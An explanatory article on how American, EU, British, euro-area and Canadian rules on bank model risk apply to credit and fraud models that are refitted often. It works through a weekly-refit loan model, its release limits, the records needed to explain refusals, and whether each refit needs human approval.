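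On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The new guidance, SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13, supersedes SR 11-7 from 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

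The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers two ways to follow a model in use. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares its output with what later happened, such as the predicted and actual numbers of defaults. If the results persistently fall outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The guidance does not specify which remedy to choose, which seems right given that the LendingClub models Shoeibi and colleagues tested needed recalibration far more than rebuilding.

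Banks generally validate a model before its first use. The agencies accept exceptions, for example for an urgent business need, if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls. A bank facing a new kind of fraud could plausibly use this exception for a canary release of a refitted model while the validators finish their work.

Banks that buy a model may never see its code, data or method. They should still learn how the vendor designed it and what data it used, and monitor the outcomes themselves. The agencies set no notice period for vendors' updates, so if a vendor refits a fraud model overnight, the bank may first learn of it from a jump in alerts. A bank could require advance notice of updates in its contract with the vendor.

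The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It covers boosted trees and other AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, but not a language model that rates payments. It also excludes deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as investigators' blocking rules and perhaps a simple program that decides whether a weekly refit goes live.

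The guidance is not enforceable. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. But the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

### What changed from 2011

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was more specific about how to handle changes.

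| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Changes to a model | Validate every material change | Let the frequency and scope of changes help determine when and how to validate |
| Old and adjusted versions | Test both against actual outcomes | No specific test |
| Use before validation | When a lack of data or another limitation prevents validation, with extra controls | In circumstances such as an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
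| Changes to code | Only approved people can make them, and the bank logs them all | General advice on documentation and controls |

Testing both the old and adjusted versions is sensible but hard to combine with frequent updates. If a loan model predicts default within a year and the bank refits it weekly, the bank will release about 52 more versions before it has full outcomes for the first. The two regulators anticipated part of this problem in 2011 and recommended early-warning measures for models with long horizons, but they did not accept these measures as a substitute for testing against final outcomes.

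The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year. In April 2026 it also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In the same bulletin, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The consultancy CRA still called the request "planned" on 9 July (*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by late November.

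On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), an AI framework for its examiners. The title follows an executive order that made "super intelligence" the official term. The uses of AI it covers include credit decisions and fraud detection, but a footnote in the full text (OCC, 2026) refers readers back to the April principles for models that are neither generative nor agentic.

According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system after material changes and adapt its controls to the system's rate of change, including for continuously updated models. The OCC framework creates no new expectations for banks. A bank that refits boosted trees every week therefore has general principles, but no American rule on when a refit becomes a new model.

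### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Its high-risk list also leaves out models that score only companies.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, after delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for assessing systems. The requirements will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* and the law firm Steptoe.

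A lender can't avoid the Act's requirements by retraining its model manually. The Act's definition of an AI system, which the website Springlex reproduces, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can meet the definition without adapting. But some provisions deal specifically with high-risk systems that continue to learn while in use.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Selective labels can create such a loop because a lender's refusals determine which loans its next model learns from.

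Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this without an outside assessor. A bank is the provider if it develops its own credit model, and becomes the provider if it buys one and substantially modifies it.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. In effect, one assessment can cover a series of a lender's future refits.

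Under a transitional rule, systems already in service when the requirements begin to apply come under them only if their design later changes significantly. This gives lenders some reason to release a model before December 2027 and keep refitting the same design. It is unclear how many refits a regulator would accept before deciding that the design had changed.

### Britain, the euro area and Canada

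The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The PRA recognises that some models recalibrate dynamically, but it still expects them to be independently validated and their performance monitored. It also says British banks should consider applying the same controls to complex decision rules that are not models but matter to the business. The program that accepts or rejects each refit could be one of these rules, whereas the American definition of a model may exclude it.

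The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025 to cover machine learning, concerns the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Under EU capital rules, a bank must get its supervisor's approval for a material change to such a model and notify the supervisor of other changes, so weekly refits would be awkward. A bank might keep a stable model for capital and refit a separate one for lending, but the rules also expect the ratings behind the capital calculation to play an essential role in credit approval, so the two models can't differ too much.

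Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI and machine learning models at federally regulated financial institutions, with controls that depend on each model's risk. Unlike the American guidance, it is not aimed mainly at institutions above a certain size.

### A loan model refitted every week

Suppose a large bank uses logistic regression to decide on personal loans. Every Monday, software refits the model on three years of loans whose 12-month outcomes are known. The new version enters service automatically if it stays within limits that the bank's validators approved in January:

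- The features, the definition of default and the training code are unchanged.
- AUC on a fixed test set is at most 0.005 below that of the January version.
- The average predicted default rate is within 10% of the rate in the newest mature loans.
- At most 1% of recent applicants would get a different decision from last week's version, and at most 4% a different decision from January's.

If a refit fails any check, the current version stays in service and a validator investigates.

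The last limit counts changed decisions because the approval rate can stay the same even when many decisions change. If the old version approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the new one refuses 300 of those but accepts 300 others, the approval rate is still 60%, but 600 people, or 6%, would get a different answer. The comparison with January is meant to keep small weekly changes from adding up unnoticed.

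Whether a given change produces a new model depends on the plan as well as the size of the change:

| Change | American guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A refit within the limits | The bank can treat it as the same model | Not a substantial modification if the initial assessment covered the plan |
| A refit outside the limits | The bank decides whether it needs validation | Substantial if it affects compliance |
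| A new feature, such as bank account data | A good reason to validate again | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance |
| Using the score for a new purpose, such as screening tenants | Analyse the new use and its limitations | Substantial if it changes the intended purpose |

Some changes are easy to overlook. For example, if one feature is an embedding from a shared large model and that model is retrained, the bank should treat the feature as changed and stop the automatic release.

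In January, the validators need to examine the refitting procedure as well as the first set of coefficients. They could replay five years of history, which gives about 260 refits. If the limits stop 26 of them, the bank can expect roughly five investigations a year. The validators could also plant faults, such as incomes recorded in cents, and check which ones the limits miss. For the EU assessment, the plan should state how far performance may move, because Article 43 covers changes in performance only if the provider determined them in advance. A plan that let the software change the model "as needed" would probably not meet that condition.

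Weekly checks are poorly suited to catching a feedback loop. This week's refusals won't affect the training data for a year, until this week's loans mature. Even then, each refit replaces only one week of loans out of about 156 (0.6%), so every version will look much like the one before. The bank would learn more by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and checking once a year whether the model overestimates their risk.

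### Explaining a refusal after the model has changed

Suppose version 9 rejects an applicant on 3 March, and the applicant complains on 1 September, when version 35 is in service. Both versions reject anyone with a predicted default probability above 8%. An average applicant's probability is 3.3%. The first two rows show how much each feature adds to the logarithm of this applicant's odds of default, compared with an average applicant.

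| | Version 9 | Version 35 |
|---|---|---|
| High card balances | +0.55 | +0.44 |
| Short time in current job | +0.45 | +0.48 |
| Predicted default probability | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

If staff run the application through version 35, they will find no refusal to explain. If they ask it for the applicant's biggest weakness anyway, it will give time in the job, although card balances counted for more in March. To reconstruct the decision, the bank needs to have kept:

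1. The exact version of the model that produced the score.
2. The applicant's features as they stood on 3 March, including any that a credit bureau has since corrected.
3. The cut-off and any separate lending rules in force that day.
4. The method used to work out the reasons, including the averages it compared the applicant with.
5. The training data, code and check results that led to the release of version 9.

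The first four are enough to reproduce the refusal and its reasons. The fifth lets the bank check whether version 9 should have been in service. A logistic regression takes very little storage, since each version is a short list of numbers. The training data takes more, though the bank can store each loan once and record which loans each version used.

Regulation B, which is enforceable independently of the model guidance, requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, at least on request. Lenders generally also have to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, during which a model refitted weekly goes through about 108 versions.

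In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in a case involving the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An explanation based on a later version of the model is unlikely to meet that requirement. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and a duty to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short for this bank, which would have deleted the March logs within days of receiving the complaint.

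### Approving each change or approving the limits

A bank could still require a person to approve every refit. The best reason to do so is that people can notice problems that nobody set a limit to catch. For example, if the government lets borrowers pause their payments during a recession, missed payments stop counting as defaults, and each refit lowers the predicted risk a little. The software may release every version, because the definition of default in the code is unchanged and the newest outcomes match the lower predictions. A reviewer who follows the news would know that defaults had fallen because of the payment pause.

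But that reviewer doesn't need to approve all 52 refits to catch this. Someone who has approved 40 uneventful versions may barely look at the next one, and would mostly be checking the same test results that the software already checks. A monthly review of whether the plan's assumptions still hold might catch more, if the reviewer can stop automatic releases.

The argument against approving each update individually is that the bank keeps using a model it knows is out of date while it waits. An opinion article in American Banker says SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 recognises the risk of not using models. This contrast is a little overdrawn, because the Federal Reserve and OCC had already warned in 2011 that if credit models were slow to reflect changes in lending standards, banks could make costly mistakes before any decline in performance became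 apparent.

A delay matters less when the labels are already old. If approval takes four weeks, the newest training data for the loan model is 393 days old at release instead of 365, an increase of 8%. For a fraud model whose labels take 30 days to arrive, the same delay raises the age from 30 days to 58. Since old loan models often rank borrowers nearly as well as new ones, approving each refit individually seems reasonable for a loan model that the bank refits once or twice a year. Individual approval is much harder to justify for routine refits of a fraud model, where delay does more harm and the EU's credit scoring rules do not apply.

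When default rates jump, a loan model may need a quick correction before validators have finished examining a full replacement. The bank can recalibrate the model's probabilities or tighten the cut-off in the meantime, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept such adjustments in their 2026 guidance. The bank should log these changes too, because a new cut-off can lead to as many refusals as a new model.

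The guidance cites no measurements of how many faulty models reviewers catch. A bank could record how many refits its reviewers reject, how many of those prove faulty when rerun on mature outcomes, and how long sound refits wait for approval.
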